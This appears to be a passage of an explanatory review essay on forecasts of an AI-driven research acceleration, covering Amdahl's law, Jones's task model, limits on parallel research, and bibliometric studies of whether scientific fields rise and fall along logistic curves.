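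In a continuous model, growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote needs rather special assumptions. One possibility is that each AI researcher's productivity rises slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this version, even though he popularised the idea of a technological singularity, because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. If progress comes in rounds that take time, the same kind of growth needs no special assumptions. It occurs whenever the gain per round grows more than in proportion to A and the rounds cannot shrink to nothing. Ord thinks an explosion is more likely to take this form, since he considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He expects the training times that Eth and Davidson discuss to reach a minimum too.

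This is a good argument against taking the six-year and eight-month dates in the models literally, but a much weaker one against a large acceleration. If automation cut a round of improvement from six months to six days, AI would improve about 30 times as fast even if each round brought no more progress than before. Someone worried that society would have too little time to adjust should care more about how short the rounds can get than about whether the curve has an asymptote.

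The argument also makes forecasting harder. An asymptote depends on how the loop behaves at every stage, so measuring r over a few years cannot prove or rule out that one is coming. Ord would still treat an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know whether r is changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

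### How an acceleration would end

The idea equation sets no upper limit on A, which Ord attributes to the equation's simple form. A more realistic equation could add a limiting term like the one in the logistic equation, which would eventually make A level off.

Eth and Davidson describe the same end in terms of r. At the physical limit of what software can do with a given stock of chips, further research could not improve it, so r would be zero. Before that, r must fall below 1, and progress would then start to slow. An acceleration can therefore end well before AI reaches the limit.

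In the reference scenario of Burtsev's model, research is twice as hard halfway to the limit as at the start, and five times as hard four-fifths of the way there. If the reproduction number starts at 2.5 and the feedback stays equally strong, the number falls to 1.25 at the halfway point and drops below 1 after three-fifths of the distance. Improvement then continues but no longer amplifies itself. Burtsev does not treat the end of one acceleration as a final ceiling, because a major scientific advance could then move the limit further away or strengthen the feedback.

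Nobody knows how high the limit is, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect it to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. They also argue that acceleration is more likely if full automation comes soon, because human researchers will have used up fewer of the available improvements and r will have had less time to fall.

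## The case for a large but limited speed-up

AI could take over most of AI research and still leave some parts as slow as before. People who expect a large but limited speed-up think these slow parts would determine the overall pace. They can accept that better AI supplies more researchers, but they doubt how much those researchers could achieve while waiting on the slow parts.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

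Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 90 days of the work. Even if AI does that work instantly, the other 10 days remain, so research becomes at most 10 times faster. If AI takes over 99 days of the work, one day remains, and research becomes at most 100 times faster.

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a whole system runs when only part of it speeds up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress:

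speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the time that AI takes over, and S is how many times faster AI does that work. As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). With f at 90%, AI that works 10 times as fast as people makes research 5.3 times as fast, and AI that works 100 times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. With f at 99%, the same two values of S make research 9.2 and 50 times as fast, so increasing S helps much more when little human work remains.

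The limit on a speed-up can be low even when AI does a great deal. Charles Jones, who introduced the idea equation, estimates that perfect automation of all cognitive labour would raise economic output by only 50% (cited in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026, *AI in Science*). Cognitive labour makes up about a third of the economy, so output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5.

Forecasters disagree about which parts of research would stay slow. Agrawal and his co-authors divide science into finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back the whole process for a long time. They also expect AI to struggle to match human judgment for about ten years, especially where data are scarce. AI research has no clinical trials, but its experiments need computing power, and someone has to decide which ideas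 deserve it. Two of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI could easily produce many ideas and that the bottleneck would be telling the good ones from the bad.

### Jones's task model

Amdahl's law leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Benjamin Jones includes them in his model, where a research team with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines so as to make the fastest progress. Three quantities determine how much AI helps:

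- the share of research tasks that machines do, including AI and older equipment such as microscopes
- how productive the machines are at those tasks
- the strength of bottlenecks, θ, which describes how far poor performance at some tasks drags down the whole

Jones calculates total research output as an average of the output of all the tasks. If θ were 1, this would be the ordinary average, and excellent work on one task could make up for poor work on another. The lower θ is, the closer the average gets to the output of the weakest task. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic average. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones pointed out that the harmonic average of one and infinity is only two. So if a team became infinitely good at half its tasks and no better at the rest, it would progress twice as fast.

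With θ at −1, his formula for the speed-up can be written as

speed-up = 1 / [ρ(1 − s) + sq/√m]²

- ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do.
- s is the share of the research budget that machines take up today.
- q is how many times larger the machines' share of tasks becomes.
- m is how many times more productive the machines become.

Jones sets s at one third, since official figures put labour at about two-thirds of research spending. If AI takes over 90% of human tasks and machines become infinitely productive, the term with m disappears. ρ(1 − s) is then 0.1 × 2/3, or 1/15, so research becomes 225 times faster. If AI can take over only 25% of human tasks, research becomes at most 4 times faster.

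The 225 is far above the 10 that Amdahl's law gives for the same 90% because it includes two more factors. Taking 90% of the human tasks out of the harmonic average gives the 10 from Amdahl's law. Perfecting the tasks that machines already do multiplies this by 2.25. The people whose tasks AI took over also all move to the remaining tasks and put ten times as much labour into each, which multiplies the result by another 10.

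The table applies the formula to a field where machines do half of all tasks at the start.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 99% | 21 | 188 | 22,500 |
| 100% | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

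Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To make a field progress ten times as fast, AI has to take over roughly half of the human tasks, however capable it is. On Jones's numbers, even the future "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks required something other than a computer. A tenfold speed-up would also require more productive machines, because if machines took over every task at their present level of productivity, research would speed up by a factor of only 2.25.

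Much depends on θ. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. However, they compared teams of different people, so the estimates may not apply to teams that replace people with AI. Jones also points out that over five decades, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17, while the productivity of the economy has roughly tripled. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet he sees no sign that economics now advances ten times as fast.

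These examples are good evidence that very large gains on a few tasks can leave a field's pace much the same. They are weaker evidence about AI that takes over most tasks, because none of those tools did. Jones himself expects that superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research resembles software design in some ways, but its reliance on experiments makes it less suited to such a speed-up.

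The model also leaves out the feedback loop. Jones treats AI's range and productivity as inputs, so faster AI research does not improve them. Each advance in AI therefore produces a single jump in the pace of research. In fields where ideas get harder to find, he expects the long-run gain to be smaller than the initial jump.

### How many researchers can work at once

Jones assumes that ten times as many people on a task get ten times as much work done. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks that research can absorb only a limited number of workers, and that this limit would still apply after AI had taken over every task. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a project to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity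 in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

The idea equation accounts for duplicated work through λ, but it doesn't limit how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.6, a company could make progress 1,000 times as fast by using 100,000 times as many researchers. Trammell proposes that the useful amount of research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current methods can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He calls these methods parallelization technology. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents.

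A limit on today's methods need not be permanent, since research can also improve the methods. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. The methods improve at least as fast as research effort grows. The limit then makes no difference, and the standard models hold.
2. The methods improve more slowly than that, but still fast enough for progress to accelerate. An explosion happens, but it takes longer.
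3. The methods improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep climbing.

The earlier example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, shows how narrow the second case can be. If the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once doubles each time efficiency doubles, each doubling of efficiency takes 93% as long as the last. If that number is the limiting factor and grows by only 87% per doubling, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. At 78% growth, the doublings all take equally long, and at 41%, each takes 15% longer than the one before. AI research with an r of 1.2 could therefore fail to accelerate because its methods of coordination did not improve fast enough for more researchers to work usefully at once.

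AI research is hard to divide up for two reasons. Experiments and training runs contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, so having more chips allows more experiments at once but doesn't shorten any single experiment. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. A company cannot avoid these problems by trying everything at once, because even if each parameter in a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be far too many possible models to store, let alone test.

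Trammell expects AI agents to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and project information, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore cause a large one-time rise in the number who can work together. AI researchers would also not leave to found competing companies. Each could become more intelligent, which would help even if adding more of them no longer did.

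Like Lambert, Trammell sees the similarity of AI agents as a disadvantage for now. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make teams of AI agents more varied than human teams, since they can alter AI models much more easily than people can alter their brains.

Trammell thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion despite the limit. He aims his argument at forecasters who infer an explosion, and especially its date, from past returns to research effort. He believes that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint in the past, so historical data contain little information about the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse made an earlier version of his point about the limit in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They suggest that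 a growing AI workforce might do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving those that are harder to share out. They still expect an enormous increase in cognitive labour to bring dramatic progress, even in fields that rely on physical experiments.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Another proposal, from his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* and quoted in a LessWrong post, is to examine past improvements to the same small model. If the improvements work independently, researchers could have found them all at once, but if each depends on earlier ones, they probably had to come in sequence. The post's author expects that AI agents will eventually be able to share their internal states directly, which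 would solve most of the coordination problem and leave the sequence of experiments as the main limit.

### When the delay lies further along

Finishing more research does not guarantee more progress, because other researchers have to notice a result, check it and understand it before they can build on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the rush to use AI in science to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth (*Could AI slow science?*, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, July 2025). They argue that scientists already publish exponentially more papers without making faster progress, and that AI is likely to widen the gap between publication and progress.

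Narayanan and Kapoor argue that publishing more papers can slow science down, not just fail to speed it up. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, and when there are too many, they tend to stick to the ones that are already well known. A new idea then has less chance of being noticed, so researchers have less reason to risk working on one. Errors also spread when nobody checks the work. Narayanan and Kapoor report that even before generative AI, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

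Solving problems too quickly can also drive researchers out of a field. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the experience of the mathematician William Thurston, who proved many of the most important theorems about geometric structures called foliations. Other mathematicians found his proofs hard to follow and thought there was little credit still to be gained, so they left the field while many interesting questions were open. AI that solves problems without helping people understand the solutions could have the same effect.

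This argument fits university science better than automated research inside an AI company. The company does not need to publish papers, and AI researchers could read far more than people can. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that companies have strong reasons to fix faulty software, because they lose customers if they don't. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *How AI could slow scientific progress*, objected that it deals with AI like the models of July 2025, while the leaders of AI companies predict something very different.

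If future AI can check results and build on them by itself, human attention need not limit progress. But a company might want its staff to understand each new model before using it to build the next, and research could then go no faster than they can understand the models.

### A shrinking human share

The limits of 10 and 100 apply only while people still do 10% or 1% of the work. As AI improves, it takes over more of the remaining work and the limit rises. If the human share fell from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the limit would go from 10 to 20 to 40. Research could keep speeding up without AI ever doing all of it.

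Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, built this into a model of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the limit as

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ describes how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If σ is zero, the formula gives the plain 10 and 100. At one half, which corresponds to a θ of −1 in Jones's model, it gives 100 and 10,000.

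Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of AI time horizons to estimate how fast the human share shrinks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Three doublings would reduce a human share of 10% to about 0.65% and raise even the plain limit from 10 to about 150.

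Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, so three doublings would take about 13 months. But part of that growth came from more computing power for training. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, which is the only part that could continue on a fixed stock of chips. With software progress alone, the same three doublings would take more than two years.

A rising limit still does not guarantee acceleration. If AI takes on more tasks while the number of chips stays fixed, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more work. AI must therefore become more efficient as well as more capable, and both must improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The human share shrank fast enough in 85% of them and efficiency rose fast enough in 56%, but both conditions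 held in only 49%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, and puts more weight on efficiency being the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

The estimate of 60% is uncertain too. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the horizon would automate only 30% of the remaining work. He also assumes that tasks much longer than those METR has timed follow the same pattern, and that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. People might still do short tasks that depend on judgment long after AI could do month-long programming projects.

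His model covers only how far AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. It is therefore a better answer to people who expect human work to remain the bottleneck than to people who expect experiments to be the bottleneck. AI with a long enough time horizon could plan and supervise a month-long training run without help, but the run would still take a month.

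## Do scientific fields really follow a logistic curve?

Chollet and Chau both base their arguments on past fields, which they believe slowed as discoveries became harder to make. The number of published papers is one of the longest records for checking this. For science as a whole, that number has not levelled off so far. In many individual fields it rises and then falls, but how often this happens and how large the fall is depend on which fields researchers include and how they count papers.

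### Science as a whole

In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) counted 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a database of scientific literature. Yearly output grew by 2.96% a year, enough to double in about 24 years. To look further back, they sorted the 756 million references in those publications by the year of the cited work. These counts grew by less than 1% a year until about 1750, by slightly over 2% until the 1920s and by about 8% until 2000. Their percentage growth thus rose from each phase to the next, whereas on a logistic curve it falls over time.

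The 8% growth estimate is probably too high. Scientists mostly cite recent work, so counting references misses many old papers and makes later growth look faster than it was. The counts of cited works also drop by about 20% a year after 2000, but only because many of the publications in the sample appeared too early to cite works from those years.

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines four databases with records going back to 1670. Over the whole period, the number of publications grew by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. Four phases with different growth rates fit the data much better than this single rate.

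| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The phases roughly match the time before industrialisation, the Industrial Revolution, a period of depressions and world wars, and the decades since. Bornmann and colleagues did not test whether these events caused the changes between phases. They tested Price's idea of a ceiling by fitting one logistic curve to the whole record. They compared models using a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The logistic curve scored 2,206, a single exponential 2,019 and the four phases −550. For the physical and technical sciences alone, the logistic curve did slightly better than a single exponential, but a series of exponential phases did far better than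 either.

Bornmann and colleagues attribute the gap between their 4.10% and the earlier 2.96% to the longer period they covered, but that can't be the whole reason, because their rate since 1952 is even higher, at 5.08%. The earlier study also measured growth in papers per year in one fairly selective database, while theirs measured growth in the running total in four databases. A slowdown in yearly output takes years to show up in a running total. If the total is growing by 5% a year when yearly output stops growing, it will still be growing by more than 3% a year a decade later. Part of the gap could therefore reflect a real slowdown in yearly output.

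Databases can also exaggerate growth by adding journals. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study by Michels and Schmoch, who found that the number of articles in the Web of Science grew by 34% between 2000 and 2008. About half of that increase came from growth in science and the rest from wider coverage.

Neither study finds saturation. Price forecast a ceiling in the 1980s or 1990s, but the total number of publications has kept doubling every 14 years, within the range he reported for earlier centuries. This is good evidence against his forecast but weaker evidence about the most recent years, because Bornmann and colleagues did not test whether growth had begun to slow within the latest phase. In their British data, growth slowed from 8.65% a year between 1959 and 1983 to 6.42% afterwards.

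The growth seems to come from more researchers, not from each one publishing more. Bornmann and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Fanelli and Larivière of the early careers of more than 40,000 scientists over the twentieth century. After adjusting for co-authorship, the study found that scientists were publishing no more papers each than before, and mostly fewer. This supports Chollet's complaint about paper counts, so the publication record is weak evidence of how fast scientists are finding new ideas.

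### The rise and fall of fields on arXiv

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked at single fields. They used about 1.5 million papers from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Authors label each paper with one or more fields, of which there were 175. For each field and year up to 2018, Singh and colleagues calculated the field's share of all arXiv papers. They then fitted a Gumbel curve to the shares:

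G(t) = (1/w) · e^(−z) · e^(−e^(−z)), with z = (t − p)/w

Here p is the year of the peak and w is the width of the curve. A Gumbel curve rises steeply and falls slowly, so only 37% of the area under it comes before the peak. If a field's cumulative output followed a logistic curve, exactly half of that output would come before the peak in yearly output.

The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields in the analysis, and it described the beginning and end of a field's life better than a symmetrical bell curve did. But the test was lenient, because a field passed unless its data differed significantly from the curve, and the data covered at most 33 years.

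The 72 fields were also selected from a larger set of 175. Singh and colleagues left out fields that had less than ten years of activity, had more than one peak, or peaked within three years of the beginning or end of the data. These criteria make sense for fitting a curve with a single peak, but they excluded any field whose share was still rising in 2018, so every remaining field had already risen and fallen. The study therefore shows what the rise and fall looks like in fields that have one, but cannot show how common it is. Singh and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative of science as a whole.

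A field's share of arXiv papers can also fall without the field publishing fewer papers. ArXiv doubled in size every six years, so a field whose share halves in six years still publishes as many papers as before. If arXiv received 10,000 papers in one year and 20,000 six years later, a field whose share fell from 4% to 2% would have 400 papers in both years.

Long after its peak, a field's share of arXiv papers shrinks at a rate of about 1/w a year if it follows a Gumbel curve of width w. Singh and colleagues put arXiv's growth rate at 0.117 a year in a 2021 preprint of the study. If arXiv kept growing at that rate, the number of papers in a field with a width of 5 years would peak about four years after the field's share did. In a field with a width of more than about 8.5 years, the number would never fall.

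A field can even lose share without any change in its own work. ArXiv began as a physics archive and later attracted many more computer scientists, which reduced physics fields' share of papers. Also, only arXiv's administrators can create field labels, and most of the labels in the study date from arXiv's early years, so a new topic may grow inside an old field without being counted as a separate field.

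The study does have some evidence about ideas. Papers from the first stage of a field averaged about two authors and tended to combine distant subjects, while those from the last stage averaged 4.5 authors, who were more specialised. The earliest papers were also the most disruptive, meaning that later papers tended to cite them without citing the work that those early papers had built on. The most original work may therefore become rarer while a field's share is still rising, so the peak in papers is a poor guide to when the supply of ideas began to shrink.

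### Fixed and shrinking ceilings

Studies of narrower topics often start from the logistic curve. Campani and Vaglio used it for organic LEDs because it was simple, though they acknowledged that real fields do not rise and fall symmetrically. Their fit implied that yearly papers would fall to less than half their peak by 2020. But adding a plateau for patents to the logistic rise and fall gave a better fit to the papers already published. They suggested that patents lead to applied papers, which would keep appearing after basic research had declined. They found similar peaks for several other materials, but yearly papers on graphene were still growing exponentially. Ho and colleagues applied a logistic curve to fuel cells in 2014 and also reported a reasonable fit.

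In Attaccalite and Barland (2012), in *Trends in condensed matter physics*, the ceiling shrinks as scientists work on a topic:

dP/dt = gP(1 − P/K)

dK/dt = −sP

P is the share of scientists working on the topic, and K is its ceiling. The first equation is the ordinary logistic one. The second lowers the ceiling in proportion to the number of people working on the topic, and s determines how fast. Interest in the topic rises almost exponentially at first and later decays exponentially, instead of settling at a fixed level.

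Attaccalite and Barland fitted a simplified version of this model to 28 topics, using physics abstracts published between 1950 and 2011. The model described them well, but some topics did not fit at all. Research on silicon, nanowires and density functional theory (a method for calculating the properties of materials) kept growing. The topics that faded mostly had limited uses in industry or other research. Those that became important in industry or as basic research tools grew at least as fast as physics overall.

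The shrinking ceiling represents discoveries, like Chollet's pool, but Attaccalite and Barland also include grants, citations and jobs, which become harder to get once a topic is no longer new. Their model cannot separate these causes, so it would fit a topic that ran out of funding just as well as one that ran out of ideas.

These results also describe each topic's share of physics papers. The total number of physics papers doubled every 16 years, growing about 4.4% a year. Topics that peaked before 1995 had an average lifetime of about 25 years, which means their share fell by roughly 4% a year, so the number of papers on a typical topic would have stayed about the same. In 11 of the 28 topics, including quasicrystals and fullerenes, the fitted decline was slower than the growth of physics, so the number of papers would still have been rising. For topics that peaked after 1995, the average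 lifetime was only ten years, short enough for the number of papers to fall too. But these later estimates are less certain, because the data included only the beginning of each decline.

The growth of carbon nanotube research looks quite different depending on the measure. According to Attaccalite and Barland's fit, the topic's share of physics papers peaked around 2006. Campani and Vaglio counted papers instead, and in 2014 they saw exponential growth with only the first signs of saturation. The two studies used different databases, which may explain part of the difference.

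### Who can join a field

Other researchers have adapted models from epidemiology, treating an idea as an infection that spreads between scientists. Scientists who might take up a topic are "susceptible", and those who publish on it are "infected" and can pass it on. In the simplest version, the pool of scientists is fixed and nobody leaves the topic. The number of infected scientists then follows exactly a logistic curve whose ceiling is the size of the pool.

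*Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (2009) applies epidemic models to research on kinesin, a protein that carries material inside cells. In these models, the topic spreads between disciplines rather than individual scientists, and a discipline that takes it up never drops it. In an older model by Goffman and Newill, reviewed in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), scientists can lose interest and become "immune". Immune scientists never take the topic up again, so any revival has to come from other people.

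In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues applied a more flexible version to the number of authors in six fields. Some of them had developed it to study how physicists took up Feynman diagrams. It allows for a period of training, for scientists who stop publishing on the topic and for new recruits to the pool. The number of authors followed an S-curve for prions (infectious proteins) and cosmic strings (a type of defect that may have formed in the early universe). But for cosmological inflation, a theory of the early universe's expansion, it grew in almost a straight line for more than 20 years.

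The model fitted all six fields, but this is weak evidence that it describes how they grew. It has nine adjustable numbers, and Bettencourt and colleagues also varied how new people joined the pool. For quantum computing, they assumed that the pool started growing only in 1990. They estimated each pool's initial size from the same author counts they fitted the model to, and their estimates ranged from 14 people for cosmic strings to about 30,000 for carbon nanotubes. With faster recruitment or more contact between scientists, the model's S-curve becomes a straight line, so the ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions about recruitment.

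Papers per author also did not follow the shape of the curve. In the fit for cosmic strings, papers rose faster than new authors, even though the growth in authors was slowing. For H5N1 bird flu, papers rose more slowly than new authors, although the field was growing fast with no sign of saturation. Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that fields grow mainly through recruitment.

Automation could remove this kind of ceiling, as it could remove Price's. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated that scientists took 1.4 to 5 years to start publishing on a topic after first coming across it, whereas trained copies of an AI researcher could start at once. A field that levelled off because it had recruited everyone who could join is therefore a poor guide to automated research.

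### What a falling paper count shows

The logistic curve is at best a rough description of some narrow topics. For topics with a single peak in publications, a steep rise followed by a slow decline seems to fit better. Some widely useful topics keep growing, and science as a whole has grown in exponential phases. When the number of papers on a topic falls, researchers may have run out of discoveries, or they may have stopped publishing for other reasons.

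Prion research began to slow in the late 1990s, after it became underfunded. The number of authors writing about cosmic strings grew more slowly as observations increasingly favoured the rival theory of inflation. Publications in the physical and technical sciences fell during the Second World War, but research continued, much of it in secret. Keyword searches can also miss work that continues under a new name.

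Attention to a field can collapse because its results were unreliable. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, examined 28,504 small subfields of biomedicine and identified 4,480 in which citations had dropped abruptly. One of their examples is research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells, which attracted great attention in the early 2000s. Other laboratories could not reproduce key results, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers. The collapse also hurt researchers who had used more rigorous methods and found effects that others could reproduce.

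More generally, a subfield was more likely to collapse if the scientists citing its work were closely connected to those who had produced it. On a measure of how far work had spread beyond such close connections, subfields one standard deviation below the average had 74% higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation above it. The count of 4,480 collapsed subfields depends on the threshold, and it falls to 918 with the strictest one that Kang and colleagues used. They also measured citations, not papers. But the pattern shows that researchers can abandon a subject because they no longer trust its results.

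Funding declined more slowly than attention. In more than 80% of the collapsed subfields, papers acknowledged new grants after the collapse. So funding can keep research going after other scientists have lost interest.

A falling paper count would be better evidence that ideas had run out if the number of researchers and their funding had stayed the same and the work had not moved to another topic. None of these studies controls for all three factors. The outlook for AI research also depends on whether it is more like a narrow topic or a broad science whose researchers move on when a topic fades. Narrow topics often fade, and a particular way of training AI might too. But the record of broad sciences gives no reason to expect research activity to level off soon, at least while the number of researchers keeps growing.

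## Is the content of science growing more slowly than its volume?

The number of papers in a field can keep rising while each one adds less, so paper counts cannot show whether knowledge is growing as fast. Counting citations gives influential papers more weight, but it does not show how wide a range of ideas they cover. Researchers have instead tried to measure the content of science by looking at the words in titles and at which papers scientists cite together.

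### Distinct concepts in paper titles

In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015), the information scientist Staša Milojević measured the range of topics in a field by the phrases in its papers' titles. Software removes general words such as "study" and splits the rest of each title into phrases of up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy". The cognitive extent is the number of different phrases in a sample of 10,000, which takes about 3,000 papers to fill. A higher number indicates a wider range of topics. The sample size is fixed because a larger sample contains more different phrases even when the range of topics is the same.

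Milojević applied the measure to about 20 million papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. The number of papers per year grew exponentially, in some cases a thousandfold, but cognitive extent grew roughly linearly and only by a factor of a few. Physicists published only a fifth as many papers during the Second World War as before it, but the range of topics did not shrink. It grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of physics papers was flat.

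*Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, Milojević's essay for the OECD, later covered the whole Web of Science from 1900 to 2020. Cognitive extent grew fastest just after the Second World War and again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. From 2004 onwards it grew slowly and in some years not at all, although the number of papers kept doubling every 15 years. It was still expanding in physics, astronomy and biology, and more slowly in mathematics, computer science, psychology and the social sciences. It appeared to have stalled in chemistry, engineering, agriculture and the earth sciences, and had been contracting in medicine since about 2009.

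The contrast between exponential growth in papers and linear growth in cognitive extent is partly a result of how cognitive extent is measured. It is the number of different phrases in a sample of 10,000, so it could not have kept up with a thousandfold increase in papers, whatever scientists had discovered. The total number of concepts in science could still be rising quickly. Each sample is also independent of earlier ones, so if scientists dropped a thousand old topics and took up a thousand new ones, cognitive extent would stay the same. The stagnation since 2004 therefore shows that papers have stopped becoming more varied, but not that scientists have stopped finding new things.

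Cognitive extent also counts synonyms as separate concepts, leaves out non-English titles, and cannot be used to compare fields, because their titles differ in style. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) adds that the measure does not account for how new or informative each phrase is, and proposes a weighted count. Milojević also points out that a narrower range of topics can help in the short term, because more people working on the same problems may solve them sooner. But future scientists may then have fewer new ideas to build on.

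### Large fields and their established papers

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that scientists faced with too many papers fall back on famous ones. They add that new ideas may arrive so fast that they compete for attention and none gets enough to spread through the field.

Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. The ranking of the most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. Across subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields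 with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

In large fields, new papers rarely became some of the most cited, and those that did got there quickly. Among papers from 1980 that ever joined the most-cited 0.1%, the typical one took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in a field with 100,000. A paper in a large field that did not attract attention at once was unlikely to gain it gradually.

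Large fields tend to be old, so their age could explain these patterns. Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of size and age in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. A tenfold increase in papers stabilized the list of leading papers about as much as 15 years of ageing did. They also followed individual authors in electrical and electronic engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1% of papers. This suggests that crowding affects even experienced scientists, though the effect is small.

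A stable list of famous papers does not prove that progress has slowed. Chu and Evans give the example of molecular biology, where the same 1976 paper has been the most cited every year since 1982, although the field has kept advancing. That paper describes a way to measure amounts of protein, and scientists can keep citing a useful method while their ideas change. Scientists may also make most of their progress in specialised subfields, where the study's broad subject categories would miss it.

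### The disruption index

Chu and Evans found that papers in large fields were also less disruptive, on an index that has since become the subject of a long dispute. The idea behind the index is that a paper that replaces earlier work makes that work less useful to cite. Its formula compares three groups of later papers, usually those from the five years after publication:

disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

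- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

If six later papers cite a paper but not its references, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The index ranges from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when none cites the references.

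Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used existing theorems to develop a method for calculating the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a paper with a low score can still be important.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) calculated the index for 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Patents also became less disruptive. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, so the average fell because the number of other papers grew. If that count is right, scientists have made major departures from earlier work at a steady rate, even though there are now many more scientists. This would fit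 Chollet's claim that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress.

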